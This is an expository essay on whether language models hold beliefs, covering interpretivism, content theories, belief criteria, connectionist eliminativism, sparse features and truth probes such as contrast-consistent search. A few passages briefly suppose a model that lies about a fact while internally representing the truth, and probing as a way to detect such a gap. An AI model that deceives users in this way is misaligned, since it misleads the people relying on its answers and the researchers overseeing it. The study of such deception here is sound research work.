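Interpretivists disagree about what evidence the interpretation must fit. As Chalmers recounts, Donald Davidson gave the interpreter only facts about behaviour, so a neuron cluster would not count as evidence. David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means, so a cluster would be one relevant fact among many. On either version, a cluster would be neither necessary nor sufficient for belief, because the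 interpretation has to make sense of the whole system.

Smolin and Wilder turned the idea into a test. They asked models 16 questions about each of several hundred cases, such as whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. The questions included probability estimates, decisions and bets. From some of a model's answers, they estimated a single number for its degree of belief about the case, then tried to predict its other answers from that number. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief also requires a particular kind of internal state.

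### How a state gets its content

Representationalists also have to explain what makes an internal state represent a particular thing, such as the Eiffel Tower. Chalmers describes two main kinds of theory, which build on information and use, the two requirements for representation. On information theories, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. For example, certain neurons in the visual system represent edges because their activity correlates with edges. On use theories, a state represents cats if it leads to processing and behaviour directed at cats.

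Probing tests whether a model carries information about something, and intervention tests whether the model uses that information. Theories of what a representation means can also be based on information or use, but Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither kind of theory is enough. Information theories work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use theories handle abstract concepts better but often leave open which of several meanings a representation has.

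Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives a formula for the information that activations $h$ carry about a property $Z$:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Suppose the property is whether a statement is true, and half the statements in a set are true. Then $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. If the activations indicate the right answer nine times out of ten, for true and false statements alike, $H(Z \mid h)$ is about 0.47 bits, so the activations carry about 0.53 bits of information about whether a statement is true.

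Under this formula, no state can carry information about a single fact that never varies. The Eiffel Tower is always in Paris, for example, so $H(Z)$ is zero. A researcher therefore has to use many statements, some true and some false. The probe then measures whether the activations distinguish true statements from false ones across the whole set, not whether they encode the Eiffel Tower's location.

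What a cluster represents also depends on which conditions count as the "relevant conditions". Suppose the Eiffel Tower cluster is also active on texts about the replica in Las Vegas. If its content depends on what it correlates with now, it represents any tower of that shape. On teleological theories, content depends instead on the environment in which the system evolved or learned. If nearly all the training text was about the tower in Paris, the cluster represents that tower, and its activity on the Las Vegas texts is a mistake.

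### Room for error

Beliefs can be false, so a theory of content has to allow for mistakes. Some notions of information don't allow for them. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris only if the tower is there. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) points out that representing something can't just be carrying information in this sense, because then nothing could misrepresent.

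Harding adds a third criterion to information and use, which is that the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. To test for use, a researcher would remove the information and see whether performance suffers. It is hard to remove only that information, because the same activations carry information about many other properties. Harding regards the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

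The third criterion helps to explain failures. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if the model has a state that can be wrong about the word. If the explanation is correct, changing that state from the pattern for verbs to the pattern for nouns should correct the judgment.

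*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves. That may be reasonable for representation in general, but a belief must be able to be false. A researcher who says that the Eiffel Tower cluster encodes a belief about the tower's location should be able to describe an activation that would count as an error. No activation would count as an error if the cluster means "whatever activates it".

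### Four criteria for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose criteria specific to belief. They accept that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation, but they recommend looking for one in language models because behaviour offers limited evidence. For example, a researcher can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but a model cannot collect winnings. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken this argument, since the strongest models' responses to hypothetical bets largely matched their other answers. The case for examining a model's internals now depends more on the possibility that its behaviour reflects shortcuts or deception.

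Their first criterion is accuracy. The supposed beliefs that a researcher reads from a model's activations should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. True beliefs would help explain why the model performs well. The criterion also has a precedent in Davidson's principle of charity, which says that we can't make sense of someone's beliefs unless we take most of them to be true. But researchers can only test accuracy on settled facts, and on those facts truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe could score highly by detecting one of these properties instead of truth.

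Coherence concerns how the readings fit together. A high reading for "Paris is in France" should come with a low one for "Paris is not in France", and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change its reading. The method must also work for logical combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of the two should add up to 1. But a consistent fiction is also coherent, so a representation of what is true in a novel where the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome could pass every such test.

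Uniformity requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Researchers could then use it where they don't already know what the model believes. Uniformity alone is weak evidence that a representation encodes belief, because a representation of whether a sentence contains "not" could also be the same for every subject.

The last criterion is use, which requires the model to rely on the representation as an agent relies on its beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If a researcher changes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should start giving worse advice, such as taking the newspaper. Use alone is also too weak a standard, because models use many representations that aren't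 beliefs, such as one that tracks whether a noun is plural. Use is hard to test, too, because a belief's effect depends on the model's aims. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from knowing the truth but use it differently.

The criteria work better together. Accuracy excludes the novel, coherence excludes many responses to wording, and use excludes information that the model ignores. They can also conflict. Strict uniformity could exclude a model that tracks the truth reliably but in a different way for each subject. A stricter accuracy requirement also makes false beliefs harder to recognise, and these may be what the researcher wants to find. Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four criteria as matters of degree and suggest starting with true beliefs, then using the same method to look for false ones.

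### Scoring the Eiffel Tower cluster

These criteria are for a general representation of truth, which could mark any sentence as true or false. A cluster for one fact can't do this, so we score two candidates. One is a landmark cluster that is equally active on all seven test sentences, and we treat its activity as a sign that the model accepts the sentence. The other is a cluster that identifies the claim about the tower, combined with a separate marker that shows whether the model accepts it. The table's last column gives the results that a defender of the belief reading would hope for.

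| Criterion | Landmark cluster alone | Cluster with a truth marker |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fails: it is active on both "in Paris" and "not in Paris", so it is right half the time | The marker is high for true claims about the tower and low for false ones |
| Coherence | Mixed: English and French agree, but so do a claim and its denial | The readings for a claim and its denial add up to about 1 |
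| Uniformity | Fails: it is inactive on sentences about plants or numbers | The same marker works for plants and numbers |
| Use | Unknown until a researcher changes it | Reversing the marker changes travel advice as well as direct answers |

Coherence allows a more precise score. Suppose the marker gives 0.9 for "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", 0.3 for its denial, and 0.95 for "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris and Proust was a French author". The first two readings should add up to 1 but come to 1.2. The combined claim should be no more probable than either of its parts, but its reading is 0.05 higher than the reading for the tower claim alone. These errors are small enough to tolerate, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. A reading of 0.9 for the denial would be a much more serious error.

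Averaging the four scores would be a mistake, because high accuracy can't make the marker a belief if changing it has no effect on anything the model does. Low uniformity is less damaging, because Herrmann and Levinstein include that criterion mainly to make the representation useful to researchers. They allow that a model that tracks truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied the criteria to real models and found that general truth directions were highly accurate, reliably used, moderately coherent, and uniform when the training data were diverse. But a direction could score high on all four criteria because it represents what most people would say rather than what is true. Representing common opinion would help a model predict human text, and on familiar facts it could look the same as representing truth.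 To separate the two, researchers need claims that most people get wrong and for which the model has learned the correct answer.

### When several interpretations fit

If a model tells a tourist that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it might believe this and aim to help, or it might believe that the tower is in Rome and aim to mislead. W. V. O. Quine and Davidson argued that even all the evidence may not decide between such interpretations. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* raises this as an objection to "thought logging", Chalmers's proposal for a system that would list a model's attitudes as they change. If several incompatible sets of attitudes fit the evidence equally well, the list will depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

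More evidence can rule out many of the alternatives. If the model believed that the tower was in Rome, it should plan a route to Rome when it has no reason to mislead anyone. Internal evidence also helps, because a model that was lying might represent the true location before giving the false one. If two interpretations predicted the same result on every possible test, choosing between them would make little practical difference. But nobody can run every test, so a thought log would need to show where the evidence fits more than one interpretation.

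### Meaning outside the model

Another difficulty is that a belief's content may depend on things outside the model. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that its oceans contain a different clear liquid, XYZ. People there mean XYZ by "water", even if everything inside their heads matches ours. Similarly, two models with identical weights and activations could have beliefs about different towers if they learned from text written on different planets. No cluster would then be sufficient for a belief about the Eiffel Tower, however well it scored.

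One of Chalmers's replies is that researchers can include facts about the environment in the interpretation, which is easy in this case because the training text came from Earth. Another is that they can restrict themselves to narrow content, which depends only on the system's internal state. In Putnam's example, "the clear liquid around here" describes what the people on both planets have in mind. A description of this kind will usually be enough to predict a model's behaviour.

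### Belief without a mind

Chalmers uses generalized attitudes, which even a thermostat can have, to avoid the objection that language models have no minds and so cannot have beliefs. Schwitzgebel similarly defines "belief*" for systems that may lack conscious experience. The definition leaves out this experience, which he considers an important part of genuine belief.

A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, brings the fact in where it is relevant, rarely denies it or claims ignorance, and draws the obvious conclusions. This pattern must also be fairly stable unless new evidence appears. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought that the models of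 the time had no belief* about which element this was, but came much closer to having one about the capital of France. Whether a model has a belief* therefore has to be judged separately for each claim.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that we can go further and use the ordinary word "belief". It holds that our everyday practice of attributing beliefs gives us some reason to attribute them to language models, provided that we understand belief in a metaphysically undemanding way. It recommends more caution about consciousness. None of these proposals shows that a model has a mind, but a researcher studying the Eiffel Tower cluster does not have to settle that, because the four criteria do not include consciousness.

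### Unstable answers

Language models sometimes give different answers to the same question, which might suggest that they have no beliefs. Chalmers replies that people make mistakes too, and that the kind of mistake matters. A model that always gives the same wrong answer probably has a false belief. If its answer depends on the wording, it may be making different judgments on different occasions without having a stable belief. Chalmers likens this to what Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. Schwitzgebel thinks dispositionalism explains such cases better than representationalism does. Moore and Botterill dispute this in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023).

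Some of the variation comes from the model's own reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and after each piece of reasoning they repeatedly asked for a probability. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before the question. Two runs of one model can therefore reach different views, so it may be better to attribute some beliefs to a particular run than to the model as a whole.

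Stability is also different from strength, as *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A model could give a 95 per cent probability that the tower is in Paris, then abandon the claim as soon as a user disagrees. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* asks whether models have any commitments that resist almost every attempt at debunking. Belief in general doesn't require that much resistance. Someone who believes a museum opens at nine will change their mind on seeing a sign that says ten, but they still believed it before they saw the sign.

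The standard for belief should be whether the model changes its view for good reasons. To test this on the Eiffel Tower cluster, a researcher could compare conversations where the user gives a credible report that engineers have moved the tower with ones where the user merely repeats that it is in Rome. If the cluster and its truth marker encode a belief, the report should affect them more than the repetition does.

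## Whether a distributed network can hold one belief separately from the rest

A person who reads a credible report that engineers have moved the Eiffel Tower gives up one belief and keeps nearly all the others. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks contain nothing that corresponds to a single belief. If human memory works like those networks, they concluded, there are no such things as beliefs. (Connectionism is the approach to psychology that models the mind as a network of simple connected units.)

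### Propositional modularity

The argument starts from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. Ramsey and colleagues think this practice assumes that beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one at a time; that they are semantically interpretable, meaning each has a content; and that they help cause other beliefs and behaviour. They call these three assumptions together propositional modularity.

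Suppose Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. On the commonsense view, there is nothing odd about this. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts the general idea that a person can lose one belief without losing the rest, but adds that people gain and lose beliefs in small groups. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, for example, he also forgets that he unplugged something.

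The causal assumption is easiest to see when either of two beliefs could lead to the same conclusion. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, he could have used only the belief about the train, even though he has known about the hotel for months.

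Most earlier models of memory fit this picture. In a semantic network, for example, each stored proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. A researcher can delete one node without changing the rest, and a search through the network can finish without activating the node for "cats have paws".

### Networks A and B

To illustrate the alternative, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to classify 16 propositions as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The first eight inputs encoded an animal and the last eight encoded a property. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The table gives the codes and the correct answers, with a dash for combinations not in the training set.

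| Property (code) | Dogs (11000011) | Cats (11001100) | Fish (11110000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur (00001111) | True | True | – |
| Paws (00110011) | True | True | – |
| Fleas (00111111) | True | True | False |
| Legs (00111100) | True | – | False |
| Scales (00110000) | False | – | True |
| Fins (00001100) | False | False | True |
| Gills (00000011) | – | False | True |

The trained network also correctly answered yes to "Cats have legs" and no to "Cats have scales", two propositions it had never received.

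Nobody can point to the part of Network A that stores "Dogs have fur". The network has 68 weights and five biases, which are constants added to a unit's sum. The code for "Dogs have fur" switches on eight of the sixteen inputs, so half of the 64 weights leading to the hidden units contribute nothing to that answer. But the 16 weights that carry the code for dogs are used for every proposition about dogs, and every answer passes through the same four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it "simply makes no sense to ask" whether the representation of a particular proposition helped to cause an answer, although the same question has a clear answer in a semantic network.

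They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences could be identified as the extra belief. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as would any number of others trained on slightly different lists, but these networks share no feature that a connectionist could describe in terms of units and weights. We ordinarily treat people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group about whom we can make useful generalisations, but in connectionist terms they would be an arbitrary collection.

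If the two networks in this demonstration started from different random weights, they would have ended up different even with identical training, so comparing them wouldn't show what the extra proposition changed.

A bigger problem is that the codes follow a pattern. Every property that belongs to dogs and cats has at least four 1s in its code, while scales, fins and gills have two each. A network could therefore get all sixteen answers right by detecting whether the animal is a fish and whether the property's code has fewer than four 1s. The same rule gives the right answers about cats' legs and scales, and about fish having eggs (11001000), so the network's success on new propositions may show only that it learned this rule. A network that had learned the rule could answer correctly without storing sixteen separate facts, and we shouldn't expect to find sixteen separate states in it. A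 better test would use facts that no rule connects, such as the locations of famous landmarks.

### From a false theory to no beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues do not claim that people lack beliefs. Their thesis is a conditional about networks with three properties:

1. The network spreads its information widely across its weights and biases.
2. Its individual hidden units have no comfortable interpretation as symbols.
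3. Researchers offer it as a model of thinking itself, and not just of the machinery that carries out some other, symbolic process.

They argue that if a network like this is the right account of human memory, then eliminativism about beliefs is true, meaning that beliefs do not exist. They offer no argument that the account is right. They expect some critics of connectionism to welcome this conditional claim, because anyone who is sure that people have beliefs can use it to conclude that memory doesn't work this way.

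The conditional still needs a step from "folk psychology is wrong about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs". Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, which did exist, whereas caloric, the fluid once thought to carry heat, did not. Ramsey and colleagues argue that beliefs are like caloric because nothing in the networks is similar enough to a belief to be identified with one. They admit that this is a judgment call.

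In *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), Stich argued that whether beliefs exist depends on how words refer to things. If "belief" refers only to something that fits nearly all of folk psychology's claims, then a few mistakes in those claims are enough to show that beliefs don't exist, and the same would be true of the objects of any theory with a few mistakes. If the word refers to whatever people have been in contact with all along, then almost no discovery could rule beliefs out. Stich came to suspect that our intuitions about reference don't settle whether the terms of seriously mistaken theories refer to anything, which would leave eliminativism, the claim that there are no beliefs, neither true nor false. We can still ask whether the networks contain separate, meaningful, active states, whatever we call them.

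### The cluster-analysis reply

A network whose weights look jumbled can have much more orderly activations. NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1987, started from random weights and learned to convert English spelling into speech sounds. It read seven letters at a time, passed them through 80 hidden units and produced the sound of the middle letter. Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the hidden activations for each pairing of a letter with a sound, then joined the most similar averages into groups, and those groups into larger ones. The resulting tree separated vowels from consonants, although nobody had built that division into the network.

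The philosopher Andy Clark took this kind of cluster analysis as an answer to the 1990 argument. In his view, the discrete, interpretable states exist at a higher level of description, as groups of activation patterns, and seem to be missing because critics look for them among units and weights. Researchers hope to use clusters of neurons in a transformer in a similar way.

NETtalk's groups stand for categories, though, and a category such as vowels, or the letter *c* sounding like *k*, isn't true or false. So even if the analysis succeeds completely, it shows only that a network can have discrete, concept-like states without having been given any, not that it has a discrete state for a proposition.

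Ramsey and colleagues discuss a version of the reply that does concern propositions. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values fix a point in four-dimensional space, and one could say that being at this point is the belief that dogs have fur. They answer that beliefs last, whereas an activation pattern exists only while the network processes the relevant input. The network can also have only one pattern at a time, but a person holds a huge number of beliefs at once.

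A defender of separate beliefs could reply that a belief is a disposition, a lasting tendency of the network to produce a particular activation pattern when it receives a particular input. The network would have this tendency even without the input, just as sugar is soluble even when there is no water nearby. Ramsey and colleagues accept that these tendencies last but deny that they are separate. The same weights produce all of them, so nobody can say that the tendency for "the train is out of service" was active on one occasion while the tendency for "the hotel is closed" was not.

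The first answer is correct, but it only rules out treating a standing belief as an activation pattern. The pattern could still be a judgment the network makes on one occasion, while the standing belief is stored in the weights. Egan sees no reason to treat judgments and standing beliefs the same way. She points out that defenders of the rival theory, on which the mind stores sentences in an inner code, also treat most standing beliefs as dispositions, because the mind can't store a sentence for everything a person believes. The argument therefore depends on the second answer, that facts in shared weights cannot act separately.

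### Two facts in the same two weights

That claim is false in general, as a network with two inputs and one output can show. The output is the weighted sum of the inputs. The network has to store two facts: the answer to question (1, 1) is 3, and the answer to question (1, −1) is 1. These weights do it:

$$w = \tfrac{3}{2}(1, 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1, -1) = (2, 1)$$

Each fact contributes to both weights. For the first question, the output is 2 + 1 = 3. The first fact's share of the weights supplies all of this. The second fact's share supplies ½ − ½ = 0, even though it is part of both weights that produced the answer. The second fact can also be deleted without deleting the first. Subtracting its share, (½, −½), changes both weights and leaves (1.5, 1.5), which still give 3 for the first question but now give 0 for the second.

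Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, built a network as a counterexample to the claim that representations in the same units and connections must all be active together. Defenders of the claim replied that the parts of the network that act separately are not truly distributed. That reply would be strained in the two-weight case, where the part that can be removed is a direction, (½, −½), that involves both weights. If we refuse to call this direction distributed because it can be removed separately, then distributed facts are inseparable by definition, and we no longer learn anything about networks from the argument.

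The example works cleanly because the codes for its two questions are at right angles, but a third question, with the code (1, 0), shows its limit. This code is half the sum of the other two, so the third answer must be half the sum of their answers, which is 2. Deleting the second fact changes the third answer to 1.5. When there are more facts than dimensions, some facts must depend on others. This supports the argument in Haybron (2000). *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks* argues that any problem with explaining a network's behaviour by particular stored facts comes from storing the facts on top of one another, not from spreading them out. Whether one belief can change without changing the rest then depends on how much the facts overlap, which researchers can measure.

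### Clouseau and the missing cause

According to Stich, Clark proposed another way to tell which belief caused an action, a counterfactual test that does not require finding a separate state. Under this test, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without that belief. If I see a car crash and call an ambulance, my belief about the crash passes the test, but my belief that cats have fur does not.

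Stich replied with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion because of his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion anyway. The test would then wrongly imply that the train belief played no part in his reasoning. Such cases are common, since people often have several reasons for the same conclusion.

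A researcher who removes a cluster from a transformer and finds the answer unchanged faces this difficulty, because the cluster may have produced the answer in the original run, with another part of the model taking over once it was gone. But if the transformer has separate features for the train and the hotel, the researcher can remove the train feature while holding the hotel feature at its original value, which nobody can do with Clouseau. If the conclusion disappears, it depended on the train feature in the original run. This repairs the counterfactual test, but only where the researcher has already found separate states for the two beliefs.

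### Smolensky and the many coffees

Paul Smolensky agreed with the eliminativists about much of how networks operate. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) holds that a network's numbers correspond to fine-grained features below the level of the concepts people consciously use. In his example, as Egan reports it, the patterns for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar each contain a part that stands for coffee, but these parts have only a family resemblance to one another.

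In Smolensky's view, describing a network in terms of concepts is an approximation that works under certain conditions, much as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. Stich drew a more radical conclusion in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary published alongside Smolensky's article. Suppose a network answers yes to "Did the hippie touch the debutante?" and researchers then retrain it to answer no. A symbolic model would make this change by adding a negation to a stored sentence. Retraining changes weights throughout the network, and generally no identifiable cluster represents the proposition both before and after. Stich inferred that if such networks prove to be the better models, mental symbols do not exist.

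Smolensky's own comparison with quantum mechanics supports a milder conclusion. Physicists adopted quantum mechanics without showing that tables and planets don't exist, and Ramsey and colleagues concede that the change may not have eliminated such objects. If belief talk is a good approximation, beliefs could likewise still exist.

Sparse features in transformers fit the coffee example fairly well. In the adjective experiment by Bolik and colleagues, changing a noun's context switched off many of its features, but a substantial share usually stayed active. The features that stayed active are a reasonable candidate for a common concept.

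### Does common sense care how beliefs are built?

Egan objects to a different step in the argument. She grants that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity, and that many networks have no separate part for each proposition, but she denies that a proposition's representation therefore has no effect. That would follow only if a cause had to be a discrete part at every level of description. Geneticists say that a gene causes sickle cell anaemia, and the gene has a distinct role in their theory. Nobody concludes that the gene has no effect just because the complex of molecules that makes it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry.

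On her minimalist view, the common-sense concept of belief requires only that beliefs be internal states with contents and effects, however they are built. Children can competently attribute beliefs by about age six, with no sign that they have any view about the underlying mechanism. Adults largely agree about who believes what, while having little idea what beliefs are made of. The requirement still excludes some systems. If Martians remotely controlled a robot's every movement, the robot would have no beliefs of its own, however human its behaviour, because its own internal states would not be causing that behaviour.

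Bogdan reaches a similar position in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*. A distributed network may satisfy propositional modularity if all it requires is a mechanism that supports discrete beliefs. If propositional modularity requires the mechanism itself to have discrete, sentence-like parts, it goes beyond anything common sense assumes.

Clark went further and denied that folk psychology needs beliefs to be straightforward causes. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, complained that everyone in the debate, himself included, had been deciding what ordinary people think by reflection alone, when the question calls for experiments. Egan's evidence about children is a start, but it shows only that they hold no explicit theory of the mechanism. Their practice could still depend on an assumption they have never thought about.

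Egan argues persuasively that beliefs need not be separate parts of the network. But if Clouseau used one belief and not the other, something must differ between that run and one in which he used both. In the two-weight network, the difference is how much each fact contributes to the output, which can't be read from any single unit or weight. A researcher trying to find a belief should therefore look for a separable effect, which may or may not coincide with a cluster.

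### Sparse features and the three properties

Transformers allow a better test of the 1990 argument than Network A did. Sparse features mainly cast doubt on the second property, the claim that hidden units have no comfortable interpretation. The claim still holds literally for polysemantic neurons, but *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes features that often match particular tokens, grammatical structures or patterns of meaning. The 1990 argument did not consider directions in activation space as an alternative to interpreting single units or the whole pattern. At the time, it was natural to assume that if the units meant nothing in particular, only the whole pattern could be interpreted.

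The objection that a network has only one activation pattern at a time is weaker for transformers, because one pattern can contain dozens of active features while thousands of others stay at zero. Researchers can therefore ask which features helped produce an answer, a kind of question that Ramsey and colleagues thought had no clear meaning for distributed networks. Arora and colleagues investigated this for the Dallas question, where changing most of their groups of neurons changed the answer.

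The first property concerns how a network stores information in its weights, and features in the activations are only indirect evidence of this storage. A feature for Paris could become active because of one compact set of weights or because of weights spread across the model. Experiments that edit a single fact test this property more directly.

The third property hardly applies, since few people offer a transformer as a model of human memory. Findings about transformers therefore could not show that people have no beliefs. For the transformer itself, the corresponding question is whether features and the connections between them fully explain its behaviour. If they did, the model would be carrying out the operations of something like a semantic network, and the 1990 argument would not apply to it. Current features fall well short of a full explanation, since GPT-4 performed worse when its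 activations were replaced with reconstructions built from them.

### From discrete concepts to discrete propositions

Tokens, grammatical structures and patterns of meaning are not propositions, so the second property could fail and propositional modularity could still be false. A model might have a clear feature for the Eiffel Tower and another for Paris, yet store the fact that the tower is in Paris in a way that nobody could separate from its other knowledge.

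Ramsey and colleagues describe how the gap could close. In some networks, single units stand for properties, and a strong connection from one unit to another can represent the proposition that whatever has the first property has the second. For instance, a connection from a unit for dogs to one for fur could represent that dogs have fur. Features in a transformer are directions, but they can have connections too. Let $e$ be the direction for the Eiffel Tower and $p$ the direction for Paris, each of length 1, and let $W$ be a matrix of weights that lies between them. Leaving aside any nonlinear step, the strength of the connection is

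$$s = p^\top W e$$

This single number depends on every entry in $W$. Adding $\delta\, p e^\top$ to the matrix changes the tower's connection to Paris by exactly $\delta$. It also changes the connection to Paris from any other feature by $\delta\,(e \cdot f)$, where $f$ is that feature's direction. A feature at right angles to the tower's is unaffected, but if the feature for the Arc de Triomphe has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the tower's, its connection to Paris changes by $0.3\delta$. A more careful edit could avoid some of these unwanted changes, as long as the directions are not too crowded. Related concepts tend to have similar directions, so facts about related things should be the hardest to change separately. The same may be true of people, since someone who learned that the Eiffel Tower had moved might also wonder about the Arc de Triomphe.

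Even a perfectly separable connection would not amount to a proposition. A strong link from the tower to Paris could reflect that the tower is in Paris, that a Parisian firm built it, or just that the two names often appear together. The link would come closer to representing the claim about location if it were active for questions about where the tower is but not for questions about who designed it.

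Some systems store discrete propositions outside the network. A language agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue goals, and it can keep its plans and observations as sentences in a file. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that such agents have beliefs and desires by the standards of Jerry Fodor, one of the firmest defenders of folk psychology. Deleting the line "The keys are in the refrigerator" removes one entry and leaves the others, just as Henry's nap removed one belief and left the rest. But the model still has to read the line and rely on it, and the line may conflict with what the model learned in training, which may not be stored as separate beliefs.

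A sparse autoencoder may be unable to separate a concept from a belief about it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that when two features always occur together, no method that learns only by reconstructing activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If a model represents the Eiffel Tower as being in Paris whenever it processes the tower's name, the autoencoder does not need separate features for the tower and its location. The lack of a separate feature would then reflect the autoencoder's training texts, and the model might still hold the belief separately. To find out, a researcher would need texts that mention the tower but lead the model to represent it as being somewhere else.

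## Testing whether activations mark a proposition as true

Researchers train probes on a model's activations to separate true statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris," from false ones. They are looking for a general truth marker, which would show whether the model accepts a given claim. If a single direction in activation space separates the two groups, they call it a truth direction.

### Training a truth probe

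The researcher first needs statements whose wording doesn't reveal whether they are true. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) filled a template about cities with equal numbers of right and wrong countries. If every sentence about France were true, a probe could succeed just by detecting mentions of France. They also wrote sets about Spanish words and about which of two numbers is larger, and made negated versions of some sets by inserting "not".

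The negated sets help to distinguish whether a sentence is true from how probable its text is. True sentences are usually more probable than false ones, but after "The city of Paris is not in", a model predicts "France", which makes the sentence false. For LLaMA-2-70B, probability and truth had a correlation of 0.85 on the plain sentences about cities and −0.63 on the negated ones. A probe trained to detect probable text did well on some sets where the correlation was positive, but worse than chance on sets where it was negative.

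Next, the researcher has to choose a layer and a word position. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and had it label the claim true or false. They then copied in activations, one at a time, from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far each copy moved the answer towards "true". Activations mattered at the city's name, at the end of the sentence, and just before the answer. They chose to read the activation at the full stop in layer 15, because the end of the sentence is the natural place for a judgment about the whole claim. The last word was a worse choice, because statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether they were true or not.

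Researchers mostly fit the direction using class averages or logistic regression. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also tries a small neural network and a support vector machine, which maximizes the gap between the two classes.

A probe's good score on new sentences from its training dataset is weak evidence that it detects truth, because those sentences share a template and a subject with the ones it learned from. A stronger test uses other subjects and other kinds of sentence. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95 per cent of statements about Spanish translations, which features specific to numbers could not explain.

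### Searching without labels

A probe trained on human labels may learn human mistakes, and people can't write labels for questions they can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels.

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One is true and the other is false, but the method doesn't use the information about which is which. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then looks for a probe $p$, with outputs between 0 and 1, that minimises

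$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

averaged over all the questions. Here $x^+$ is the "Yes" text and $x^-$ the "No" text. The first term penalises a probe if its outputs for the two texts don't add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. The other term penalises indecision. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 are perfectly consistent but give a loss of 0.25.

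On average, CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with incorrectly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. CCS on the same model stayed at about 83 per cent, which suggests that the model's activations still contained information that was not reflected in its answers.

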